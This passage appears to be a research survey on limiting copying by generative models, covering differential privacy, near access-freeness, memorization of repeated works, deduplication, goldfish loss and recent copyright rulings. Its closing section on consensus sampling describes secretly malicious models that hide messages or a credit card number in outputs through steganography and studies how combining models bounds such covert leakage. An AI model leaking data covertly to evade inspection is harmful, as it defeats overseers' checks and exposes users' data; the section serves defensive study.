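How fair this is to users depends on κ. If the theorem guarantees only κ = 0.1, a blameless user may copy one time in ten even when the dataset is golden, and would still have to pay. If κ is 10⁻⁹, a copy is much stronger evidence that the user was not blameless. The rule also assumes that the provider trained the model with differential privacy. Cohen considers both differentially private training and making the data golden infeasible for pretraining, but thinks they may be practical for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

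### The Access–Similarity framework

Saha and colleagues ask whether a model's weights contain a protected work, leaving the user out of the analysis. They turn access and similarity, the two things a copyright owner must prove, into two games between the owner and the developer.

In the *access game*, the developer flips a coin to decide whether to train with or without the items that share protected expression with the work. The owner gets the work, the rest of the training data and the finished model, and must say whether those items were used. The developer claims, for example, that no test that makes false accusations at most 1% of the time can detect real access more than 5% of the time. The two percentages can be whatever the developer can support.

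In the *similarity game*, the model has trained on the work. The owner gets the model, the rest of the training data and partial information about the work, such as its caption, and tries to reconstruct the work. The owner succeeds if the result is close enough to the original by an agreed measure. The developer claims that no method succeeds with more than a certain probability.

Saha and colleagues call their framework *auditable* because an owner can refute either claim by producing one attack that beats the stated limit. They argue that NAF and clean-room protection lack this property. They are right about clean-room protection, under which a developer can blame the user for any copy. But an audit can only refute a claim, because a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Audits are also hard to carry out, because the probabilities are averages over many training runs and an owner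 in court has only one finished model.

Differential privacy is enough to support both claims. A test with a false-accusation rate of b detects access at a rate of at most e^ε·b + δ, and essentially the same bound limits both extraction and reconstruction.

The similarity game lets attackers try anything, so this result protects against deliberate copying, but only of works the attackers could not already guess. Cohen's theorem allows users to know the work by heart, provided they do not try to copy it. Saha and colleagues do not require a golden dataset, but their privacy guarantee must jointly cover all the items that share the work's expression, which makes ε larger.

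They compared DP with CP-k by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of texts and the image generator Stable Diffusion on two sets of images. Each set had 1,000 items. The table shows the percentage of training items that a membership test detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of items outside the training set. Random guessing would detect 1% of training items.

| Fine-tuning data | No protection | CP-k, three settings | DP, ε = 50 | DP, ε = 5 |
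|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics abstracts | 85.2 | 78.4–82.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Short stories | 83.0 | 68.3–78.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Pokémon pictures | 70.5 | 73.9–79.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Varied web images | 4.0 | 6.2–11.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Private training reduced detection almost to chance, even at ε = 50, but the theorem does not guarantee this. At ε = 5 and a false-accusation rate of 1%, even the tighter version of the bound allows a detection rate as high as 99.3%, so a better test might still succeed.

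The comparison also favours DP in two ways. First, the private models made fewer passes over the data than the others (10 versus 25 for language, 25 versus 50 for images), and fewer passes usually mean less memorization, with or without noise. Second, a membership test measures what a model has stored, while CP-k is only meant to control what it outputs.

The reconstruction test is fairer to CP-k because it is based on outputs. The attacker generated ten responses to a training item's own prompt, picked the one that the membership test rated most like training data, and compared it with the original. Private training made these attacks much less successful, while stricter CP-k settings helped little. The stricter settings may have helped little partly because Saha and colleagues set the threshold so that CP-k accepted a fixed share of responses, at least a quarter. If a model copies in nearly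 all of its responses to a prompt, some of the accepted ones must be copies.

Judging by the quality scores, privacy protection did little harm to the text, but these scores measure only general quality. On a scale of 1 to 5, the fluency of the stories fell from 3.86 without protection to 3.58 at ε = 5, and that of the abstracts from 3.07 to 3.01. The private models' text was more predictable to a separate language model than the unprotected models' was. Saha and colleagues suspect that private training had removed details specific to the training data. They do not report scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the private models learned from the 1,000 items.

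## Works that appear many times in the training data

Differential privacy limits the effect of a single training item, and the simplest form of near access-freeness assumes that each protected work appears in only one item, but a popular work can appear in many. A web crawl may contain a famous novel as several pirated files and thousands of quotations in reviews, essays and fan sites. Each extra item weakens the guarantee, and models also tend to memorize the most frequently repeated works most.

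### How memorization grows with repetition

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the most widely corroborated finding about memorization is that repeating a text in training makes it easier to extract. The number of copies in a real training set is usually unknown, so the best evidence comes from text that researchers insert themselves. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each, after removing any documents that already matched them.

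Memorization rose with the number of copies. In the larger model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but verbatim reproduction began to increase only at 16 copies. The smaller model needed more copies, and the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Memorization also depended on when the planted texts appeared in training. A model that saw them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than usual.

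*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that, in ordinary left-to-right training on books, each further copy of a text increased memorization less than the one before. A model also trained to fill gaps in text memorized little when there were few copies, but its extraction rate rose more steadily and exceeded the left-to-right model's at the largest number of copies.

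For published books, researchers use popularity as a rough substitute for the number of copies in the training data. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, tested a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 32 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The similarity between the model's continuations and the real text had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of reader ratings on Goodreads. Similarity was highest for *The Communist Manifesto* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Some of the obscure books may not have been in the training data, which would strengthen the correlation without being evidence about repetition. Cooper and colleagues' study of 200 books fits the same pattern, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter*, but almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

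Models seem to memorize popular books more mostly because the training data contains more copies of them. When Wei and colleagues planted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, the smaller model memorized both alike, and the larger one memorized the popular ones only slightly more.

### Near-copies and scattered fragments

Altered copies of a text can also make it easier to detect in the training data. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted 100-token sequences and altered versions of them into training data, then continued training four small models on it. They calculated how many exact copies would have made the original sequence equally easy to detect. The first two rows below give the range across the four models, and the other rows are for one model with 1.3 billion parameters.

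| Altered version | Equivalent number of exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Five 20-token pieces in order, with 10 random tokens between them | 0.70 |
| The same five pieces scattered through the training data | 0.48 |
| Ten 10-token pieces scattered through the training data | 0.31 |
| A machine-written paraphrase | 0.13–0.34 |

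By this measure, quoting a whole passage twice over in scattered 20-token pieces has about as much effect as including one full copy. A model could therefore memorize a page that no single website reproduces in full. The main test detected membership, but extraction followed a similar pattern. It is less certain that large models trained from scratch behave the same way.

Paraphrases contributed to verbatim copying mainly through the words they shared with the original, but they can still teach a model the content. Wei and colleagues trained one model on varied paraphrases of invented biographies and another on exact copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from a name alone. Plot summaries of a novel may likewise increase verbatim copying only a little but non-literal copying a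 lot.

### What repetition does to a privacy guarantee

Let P₀ be the probability that an attack extracts a passage from a model that never saw it, and Pₖ the probability when k training items contain it. Differential privacy limits each step from one count to the next:

Pₖ ≤ e^ε · Pₖ₋₁ + δ

Applying this k times gives

Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · P₀ + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The proof treats an item that quotes two sentences of the passage just like one that contains all of it.

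For a work that appears k times in the training data, Che and colleagues extend their rule for pure DP to require a min-entropy of at least kε·log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ), where m is the number of guesses and τ the acceptable risk. Because of the first term, the required length of a passage grows with the number of copies. The table assumes 1,000 guesses, a risk of one in a million and 3 bits per token.

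| Copies | Tokens required at ε = 2 | Tokens required at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 49 |
| 100 | 107 | 395 |
| 1,000 | 972 | 3,858 |

With ten copies, the guarantee still covers a paragraph. With a thousand, it covers only passages of several pages.

The second term is a bigger problem, because a longer passage does not reduce it. The standard group bound replaces every term in the brackets with the largest one, which gives k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is 0.53 at eleven copies and 4.3 at twelve, where it no longer limits anything. (The conversion quoted earlier for *VaultGemma* is slightly looser and fails at eleven.)

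Summing the series exactly, and using the tighter expression for probabilities that are no longer small, extends the guarantee by only about one copy. The bound is then 0.41 at twelve copies and 0.92 at thirteen.

Much more is recoverable from the full trade-off function. For a procedure that adds Gaussian noise once, a single number μ describes this function. Che and colleagues give the extraction bound for one copy as Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), where κ is the chance of guessing the passage and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the bound k times replaces μ with kμ. A value of μ of about 0.33 corresponds to ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For a 300-bit passage, the three methods give these limits on extraction:

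| Copies | Standard group bound | Exact sum for (ε, δ) | Full Gaussian trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁶ |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.0076 | 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 12 | none | 0.41 | 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 20 | none | almost 1 | 10⁻⁴² |
| 50 | none | almost 1 | 0.0001 |

The failure at twelve copies thus comes mostly from describing the privacy loss with only two numbers. However, the last column is optimistic for a real training run, because DP-SGD only approximates a single release with Gaussian noise, and the approximation is least reliable for very small probabilities. A developer would therefore have to calculate the trade-off for k copies directly. Even the Gaussian bound fails at a little over 60 copies, and a famous passage may have far more.

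Che and colleagues also found the exact maximum by which k copies can raise a memorization score between 0 and 1 under pure DP. It is 1 − e^(−kε/2) when k is even, with a similar formula when k is odd. For two copies at ε = 1, the maximum is 0.632, while the usual group bound gives 0.762. This result does not apply to DP-SGD, which is not pure DP, and it limits scores rather than extraction. For a long passage under pure DP, the exact calculation follows e^(kε)·κ until the probability is already large, so it offers no useful improvement.

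These are all worst-case limits. In the tests described earlier, private fine-tuning prevented extraction even of strings that occurred eight times. Clipping the combined gradient of all the items that contain a work would extend the formal guarantee to popular works, but it requires finding every copy, and a developer who could do that could delete the extras instead.

### More shards for near access-freeness

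Vyas and colleagues handle repeated works by training more models. If no work appears in more than m items, the developer splits the data into m + 1 shards and trains a model on each. At least one shard contains no copy of the work, so the model trained on that shard can serve as the work's safe model. For max divergence, CP-Δ gives each output the smallest of its m + 1 probabilities and divides by the total, Z, which guarantees a bound of log₂(1/Z) bits. For KL divergence, it uses the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the smallest, and the bound is (m + 1)·log₂(1/Z) bits.

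To protect works that appear up to m times, each model can learn from only 1/(m + 1) of the data. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, protecting works that appear up to 999 times would leave about 15 billion tokens for each of 1,000 models, and the system would have to run all of them for every response.

Splitting the data into more shards weakens the models and can also suppress more facts. With two shards, CP-Δ can suppress facts that occur in only one document; with m + 1 shards, it can suppress any fact that occurs in m or fewer. Using 51 shards to protect a poem that occurs in 50 documents can therefore also suppress any fact that occurs in 50 or fewer.

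Two shards are enough if all copies of each work are in the same shard. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping items by content or author, though they expect the grouping to be approximate. An essay that quotes ten novels makes this harder, because it would have to go in the same shard as every copy of all ten. With a random split, ten copies of a work have only a 0.2% chance of landing in the same half. If they don't, both models may memorize the work, and taking the smaller of their two probabilities would then still leave its probability high. The measured k could even be close to zero, because the two models agree. CP-Fuse failed in this way in the earlier test on overlapping data, where it reproduced nearly half of the stories.

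### What deduplication removes

Developers already remove many repeated texts because this saves computation and often improves the model. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a comparison in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without exact and near-duplicates.

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes the two usual methods of deduplication. Exact matching deletes any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere in the dataset. Fuzzy matching estimates how many short word sequences two documents share and deletes one of the documents if the overlap is high. The developers of GPT-3 and Pythia used fuzzy matching, and the developers of the RefinedWeb dataset used both.

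Fuzzy matching misses passages shared by documents that otherwise differ. SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens, was made by using fuzzy matching to remove about half of a larger collection. Shilov and colleagues still found more than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens that each occurred at least 1,000 times in it. For 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that differ only in the name and a few details. Adding 50-token exact matching would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each sequence.

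A typical book review quotes a sentence or two, which is too short for exact matching at 50 tokens to catch, and the review as a whole resembles no other document. A shorter threshold would catch more, but cutting every repeated 20-token string would remove pieces of ordinary documents.

Some repeats are a problem for copyright but are hard to detect automatically. A translation shares almost no tokens with the original. A parody or a licensed film script may share characters and scenes but few sentences. The paraphrase results suggest that such texts add little to verbatim memorization. However, a dataset with both a novel and its translation still fails Cohen's golden condition, even if the translation is licensed.

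### Is golden data feasible?

Cohen considers golden data practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. Pretraining would require too many comparisons. At *VaultGemma*'s scale of about 12.7 billion sequences, roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs might share a source. Software could rule out nearly all of them, but no software reliably recognizes a parody, and whether one work derives from another is partly a legal judgment.

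Cohen points out that an expert only has to decide whether two items stem from the same copyrighted work, not trace each item's full history. A fine-tuning set of 20,000 items has about 200 million pairs, however, so the expert would still need good software to find the doubtful ones. The developer could also commission new works with a known history, or require suppliers to record what each work derives from.

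Like private fine-tuning, a golden fine-tuning set does not protect anything that the base model memorized in pretraining. If the base model was trained on a novel, the clean room also contains a model trained on that novel.

### Goldfish loss

A less demanding approach leaves the copies in place but stops the model from learning them completely. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed goldfish loss in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* The model reads every token during training but is not trained to predict some of them, typically one in four. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess those tokens and will probably depart from the original text.

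Goldfish loss computes a hash of the preceding 13 or so tokens and skips the next token if the result falls in a certain range. The same preceding tokens always give the same decision, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If it chose the skipped tokens at random each time, the model would eventually learn all of them from different copies.

Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with goldfish loss. Benchmark scores hardly changed. The main drawback is a weaker training signal. Because goldfish loss skips one token in four, the model needs a third more text to train on the same number of tokens. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, reports that using the method throughout pretraining strongly suppressed verbatim recall.

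There is no proof that the method prevents copying, because the model may guess the skipped tokens. In a 100-token passage with 25 gaps, it would have to guess about 75 bits if each missing token had a surprisal of 3 bits, but far fewer if the gaps fell on words like "of". Near-copies weaken the method further. If two versions differ in a tenth of their tokens at random, about three quarters of the positions have some difference in the 13 tokens before them. At those positions, the program decides separately for each version whether to skip the token, so the chance of skipping it in both falls from one in four to one in sixteen.

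Goldfish loss also does little to hide that a text was in the training data, because the model still learns the other three quarters.

### Openly licensed data

Training only on public-domain and openly licensed text excludes most complete copies of protected books, but not quotations from them. A critic who publishes a review under an open licence can license their own sentences but not the lines they quote from a novel. People also upload works under licences they had no right to grant.

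The evidence so far is fairly reassuring for long passages, since TinyComma on its own showed no heavy overlap with the novels in the Anchored Decoding tests. However, TinyComma has only 1.8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize text from fewer copies.

A developer could search the open data for passages from known protected works and delete them, but exact matching would not be enough. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model has effectively trained on a sequence if the data contain a near-verbatim version of it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* also warns against deciding what a model has seen by matching short token sequences.

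## Whether a statistical bound matches what copyright law calls copying

The guarantees described so far limit how much a model's outputs can depend on particular training items. A court in a copyright case must decide whether the defendant took protected expression from a work, and whether an exception allowed it. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that these standards differ too much for a bound to serve as a test of infringement.

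### Too strict and too lenient

Elkin-Koren and colleagues group differential privacy and near access-freeness (NAF) under the name *algorithmic stability*, because both require that removing one work barely change the result. Their argument has five steps:

1. A stability bound treats an output as safe if the model would have been almost as likely to produce it without the work.
2. Copyright law allows, and even encourages, new works that draw heavily on older ones.
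3. A stability bound therefore suppresses some lawful outputs.
4. Copyright law also forbids taking a work's protected expression indirectly, from a copy, an adaptation or a set of excerpts.
5. A model can do this without having trained on the work itself, so a stability bound also permits some unlawful outputs.

A developer can easily exempt works whose copyright has expired by applying the bound only to protected works, but unprotected material inside a protected work is harder to exempt. In *Nash v. CBS*, a US court let the broadcaster CBS draw on a writer's theory about the capture of the gangster John Dillinger. The court treated the theory and its evidence, such as physical differences between Dillinger and the corpse, as unprotected facts. Suppose only one book in a training set contains this theory, and a safe model trained without the book proposes it with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. At k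 = 20, a near access-free model can propose it at most about once in a million responses, even though anyone may lawfully repeat it.

Fair use raises a similar problem. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the rap group 2 Live Crew had copied substantial parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the US Supreme Court accepted that a parody could be fair use. A model without access to the song could hardly parody it, and neither could a system that must stay close to such a model. The problem is greatest for parodies and critical quotations, which lawfully reuse a lot of expression, and smaller for facts, since many are short enough to fit within the budget.

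Elkin-Koren and colleagues use the facts of *Warhol v. Goldsmith* to show that stability bounds can also be too lenient. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith had licensed her photograph of the singer Prince as a reference for one illustration, but Andy Warhol made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph without having trained on it. The output might infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if Warhol's pictures were lawful. Yet because the photograph was never in the training data, the real model is its own safe model and k is 0, the strongest possible guarantee.

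Indirect copying of this kind is common in music cases, where songwriters usually prove access to a composition by showing that the defendant had access to a recording of it.

Cohen accepts both criticisms but calls the claim that copyright can be reduced to privacy a straw man. Cohen is looking for a sufficient condition, one that prevents infringement whenever it holds, even if many lawful outputs fail it. The condition may be too strict, which leaves room for improvement, but it must not permit infringement. Cohen's theorem therefore requires a golden dataset, and Warhol's 16 pictures would not qualify because they all derive from one photograph.

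This is a good answer to the objection that the bound is too strict, although the strictness still reduces model quality. It answers the objection that the bound is too lenient only where the data are golden, a condition Cohen considers hopeless to meet in pretraining.

NAF lets the developer choose a safe model that has seen the work but learned only what the law allows. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why NAF may still block lawful uses of the work. Suppose the safe model for a song writes a certain lawful parody of it in 1% of its responses, while the safe model for an unrelated novel, which never saw the song, does so with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A near access-free system has to stay within k bits of both, so at k = 20 it can write the parody with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰, even though the parody takes nothing from the novel.

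A developer could avoid this by training the novel's safe model on everything except the novel, including the song. But that requires a separate model for every protected work, and there is no known way to train a model to learn from a song only what copyright law allows.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use statistics to measure originality. The more often an element of a work appears in a large collection of other works, the less original it probably is, and the more freely others may use it. Such a measure could help a judge apply the existing legal standard, but it would not give a developer a guarantee in advance.

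### Copying that would have happened anyway

Cohen quotes and accepts a narrower objection to NAF from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2025). Independent creation is lawful, but someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere.

NAF therefore fails as a defence once a copy has appeared. The developer's model trained on the work, so it had access, and the behaviour of a hypothetical model doesn't change that. NAF can still help predict whether a copy will appear. If k is small and the safe model would almost never produce a passage, the developer's model almost certainly won't produce it either. Cohen concludes that the focus on access is misplaced, and that any protection NAF offers comes from making similar outputs rare.

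The forecast is reassuring only if the safe model is unlikely to produce the protected text. Suppose the safe model was not trained on a certain novel but learned a famous passage from a fan site, and reproduces it in one response in ten. A real model that does the same has a k of 0, but its copies may still infringe. Lee and colleagues describe this situation, which has the same cause as the problem with Warhol's pictures.

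Simple works are a problem even without a hidden copy. Suppose a safe model writes a certain short melody by chance once in 10,000 tunes, and the real model writes it equally often. Over a million tunes, each produces about 100 matches. A developer using the safe model could claim independent creation for all of them, but one using the real model would have to persuade a court, despite proven access, that training on the melody had made no difference.

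### Short phrases, characters and plots

The guarantees work best for long passages, but copyright has no fixed minimum length. Short phrases are normally unprotected, but copying even a few words can be unlawful if they capture the heart of a work. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of "E.T. phone home". If that phrase is five tokens long and has 3 bits of surprisal per token, its total surprisal is 15 bits, and a budget of k = 20 bits would provide no protection. Even with a surprisal of 30 bits, the phrase could appear about once in 1,000 responses.

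Differential privacy with ε = 8 would in theory limit the 15-bit phrase to about 9% of responses to a fixed prompt. But such a well-known line occurs in far too many training items for that bound to apply.

A character has no fixed wording or appearance, so a guarantee would have to cover every description or picture that a court might recognize as that character. The event bound allows this in principle, if someone can estimate the safe model's chance of producing any of them. A safe model trained on data without Darth Vader would probably never produce a recognizable picture of him, so the bound could be strong. That model would be hard to build, because removing the *Star Wars* films from the training data would still leave many posters, toys, costumes and parodies.

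Whether copyright protects a plot depends on how detailed it is. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), the court said that protection cannot be limited to the literal text, but it still ruled against Anne Nichols, the playwright who had sued. Her play and Universal's film both had a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father, the marriage of their children, grandchildren and a reconciliation. The court considered this outline too general to protect. A safe model asked for a comedy about feuding families might well produce a similar one.

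Each added detail makes a chance match less likely and legal protection more likely. A bound is therefore weakest for general outlines, which copyright law mostly doesn't protect. But improbability is only a rough guide to protection. The Dillinger theory is improbable but unprotected, and "E.T. phone home" may be protected even though it is short enough to be fairly probable. A developer would also need to know how often a safe model reproduces a detailed plot by chance, and there are no good estimates.

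### Whether the weights themselves are a copy

If a model's weights count as a copy of a work, making or distributing the model could infringe copyright even if no user receives a copied passage. Lemley and Cooper describe two courts that reached opposite conclusions on this question in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, and that reproducing the lyrics in its outputs also infringed copyright. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Both are first-instance decisions.

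According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research, and the London court on expert witnesses. The paper warns that it is still unclear how memorization relates to copying in the legal sense.

Lemley and Cooper report that no US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy. US courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of a work just because it was trained on that work. They think courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if that work is easy to extract in the model's outputs, though they find this result unsatisfying as policy. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which researchers extracted almost whole, but not of *Sandman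 Slim*, which it barely memorized.

Differentially private training suits the functional test well, because its bound covers anything anyone does with the weights. If a long passage occurs in only one training item, a developer could argue that no method can realistically extract it, and that the weights therefore contain no copy. The argument is much weaker for famous works, whose owners may be the most likely to sue, because those works occur in many training items.

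Output bounds fit less well because they leave memorized works in the weights. The developer could argue that extraction is not straightforward if a court examined the finished service, including its decoding rule, but that rule would be irrelevant if the court examined the weights alone. The Munich case did not test this distinction because the lyrics had appeared in ChatGPT's outputs.

### Copies made for training and copies fetched from the web

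Most copyright suits against AI developers challenge the training itself, and none of these guarantees addresses that claim, because even a developer who uses differential privacy must first copy the works into a dataset. Lemley and Cooper cite two California rulings from 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, that accepted such copying as fair use. The judge in the Meta case emphasized that the authors had given too little evidence of harm to their market. In the same year, a Delaware court rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence, mainly because its legal research tool was meant to compete with the copyright owner's.

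In the Delhi High Court case *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), the news agency ANI claims that OpenAI infringed its copyright both by storing its articles for training and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused a temporary injunction. The judge held that even temporary electronic storage counts as reproduction, whatever its purpose, but found that OpenAI's storage of the articles fell under India's fair dealing exception, which covers "private or personal use, including research".

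According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, an analysis by an Indian law firm, the judge accepted evidence that OpenAI trains its models to write new responses rather than reproduce their training material, and this counted in favour of treating the storage as fair. A proven bound on copying would be stronger evidence of the same kind and so might help, though the judge also relied on the lack of evidence that ANI had lost business and on the public benefits of ChatGPT.

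ANI's claim about outputs failed for lack of evidence. Its examples dated from after the models' training data ended and seemed to come from pages that ChatGPT had fetched from the web, so they could not show memorization. The judge also found that the outputs were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, even though ANI had used prompts designed to force copying. The judge distinguished the Munich case partly because ordinary prompts had produced the lyrics there. Cohen also separates users who induce copying from those who do not, but the judge was weighing the evidence in one case and did not set a general rule.

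A bound on what a model memorizes in training would not have applied to ANI's examples, because fetched text enters through the prompt. A developer would need a method that protects retrieved documents, such as private prediction or CPR. This gap is likely to matter more as more chatbots search the web before answering.

The Delhi ruling is provisional. Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, quotes the judge's finding that ANI had not shown memorization or regurgitation, but Intepat notes that both questions remain open for trial. ANI has also appealed, arguing that fair dealing is narrower than American fair use and does not permit commercial exploitation on this scale. In September 2026, two appeal judges ordered OpenAI to respond and set another hearing for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge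 to copyright ruling* (2026).

The US rulings on outputs that Lemley and Cooper cite are also preliminary. In 2024, a California court dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on a work infringes the copyright in that work. If that claim had succeeded, a bound on similarity would have offered no protection. In 2025, a federal court in New York let two sets of claims against OpenAI proceed, including one involving *The New York Times*. The plaintiffs allege that some outputs are substantially similar to their works, which is the kind of claim a bound might help prevent.

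### What a certificate could do in a dispute

A model may produce a copy even though its developer has a certificate, meaning a proven bound on the probability of copying. The certificate would not show that the output was lawful. If the bound was very low, the copy would even raise doubts about whether the certificate's assumptions held.

Suppose a certificate limits the risk of copying to 10⁻¹² per response, but there is a 1% chance that a hidden duplicate or a software error has made it invalid. Suppose also that if the certificate is invalid, the model copies in one response in a thousand. If a copy appears, the odds are about ten million to one that the certificate was invalid.

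A certificate could still be evidence that the developer had taken care. In the United States, this would usually not prevent liability because, as Cohen notes, copyright infringement is generally subject to strict liability. (Some scholars argue that the case law requires some element of volition or causation, which might help a user who received a copy without asking for one.) But care could affect the damages. Under section 504 of the US Copyright Act, statutory damages normally go up to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer who had measured and limited the risk would have a better argument that the infringement was not wilful.

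Certificates may be more useful for indemnities, in which a provider promises to cover its customers' copyright losses. Many AI companies already offer these, with exceptions. In June 2025, OpenAI's terms excluded outputs that a customer had modified or combined with another company's products. A bound would help a provider estimate what the promise might cost. If the bound were 10⁻⁹ per response, a billion responses would contain at most one copy on average. If each copy cost $100,000, the expected cost would be at most $100,000. With a bound of 10⁻⁵, the same number of responses would contain at most 10,000 copies on average, and the expected cost would be at most $1 billion.

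A contract can also avoid much of the mismatch with copyright law, because the two sides can define a copy themselves, such as 50 consecutive words from a protected work. Cohen's proposed rule would make payment depend on how often the work appears in the training data. A customer would still need separate protection against claims about characters and plots.

None of the rulings from Munich, London and Delhi relied on a formal bound, and no court or regulator appears to have accepted one as proof that a model does not infringe.

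## Output bounds as a tool for alignment beyond copying

The event bound behind near access-freeness holds for any set of outputs, so it can also limit how often a system produces a hidden message or a dangerous recipe, relative to a reference model. Researchers have applied this idea to models that may be secretly malicious, to chatbots that should keep to one subject, and to models trained to maximize a reward. In each case, the guarantee is useful only if the reference model rarely produces the unwanted outputs itself.

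### Consensus sampling

Some harmful outputs look harmless, such as a program with a security hole that no reviewer finds, or a picture that carries a secret message through steganography, which hides information in ordinary-looking content. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that nobody can reliably detect such things by inspecting the output, no matter how intelligent the inspector is. Output probabilities can still reveal them, because a model that hides a message in a picture gives that exact picture a far higher probability than models that hide nothing do.

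The method combines k models, of which the developer assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities divided by the mean of all k.
4. After a rejection, try again. After R rejections, abstain.

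With k = 3 and s = 2, three possible outputs might fare like this:

| Probabilities under the three models | Mean of the two lowest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.3, 0.3 and 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 75% |

An output that only one model would produce never gets through, but one model cannot veto an output that the other two agree on.

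Each attempt draws an output with probability equal to the mean of its probabilities under all k models, so it returns that output with probability equal to the mean of the s lowest. This is never more than the mean over the s safe models, whichever they are. Summing over all harmful outputs and R attempts shows that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models each cause some harm once in a billion responses to a prompt, and R is 10, the combined system causes it at most once in 100 million, even if the third model is malicious. Nobody has to define the harm in advance. With s = 1, the method uses only the lowest probability, much as CP-Δ does.

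The risk bound needs no further assumption, but guaranteeing an answer with high probability requires that a majority of the models be safe and that the safe ones overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. For k = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, Kalai and colleagues prove that the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten attempts. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 attempts, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. They prove that no other way of combining the same models improves on this trade-off in the worst case.

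The main practical obstacle is that overlap shrinks as outputs get longer. The two 350-million-parameter models that Vyas and colleagues trained on separate parts of one dataset diverged very little per token. Even so, if every token diverged by the average amount, their overlap would be at most about 2% for a 200-token response and about two in a billion for 1,000 tokens. Models from different companies are less likely to share a hidden fault, but they probably overlap even less. Kalai and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes the answer. The outputs would overlap more because the same model would write them all.

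The method also limits the information a malicious model can covertly leak to log₂(R + 1) bits per response. With R = 10, the limit is about 3.5 bits, so leaking a 67-bit credit card number would take at least 20 responses. As with near access-freeness, small leaks add up over many queries.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on such a number, using the image model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images, and the third hid the number in each image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, whereas consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. The theory predicts 50% and 6%, and the results are consistent with this given how few prompts there were. However, the two sources that generated ordinary images were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and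 the experiment did not test the main obstacle.

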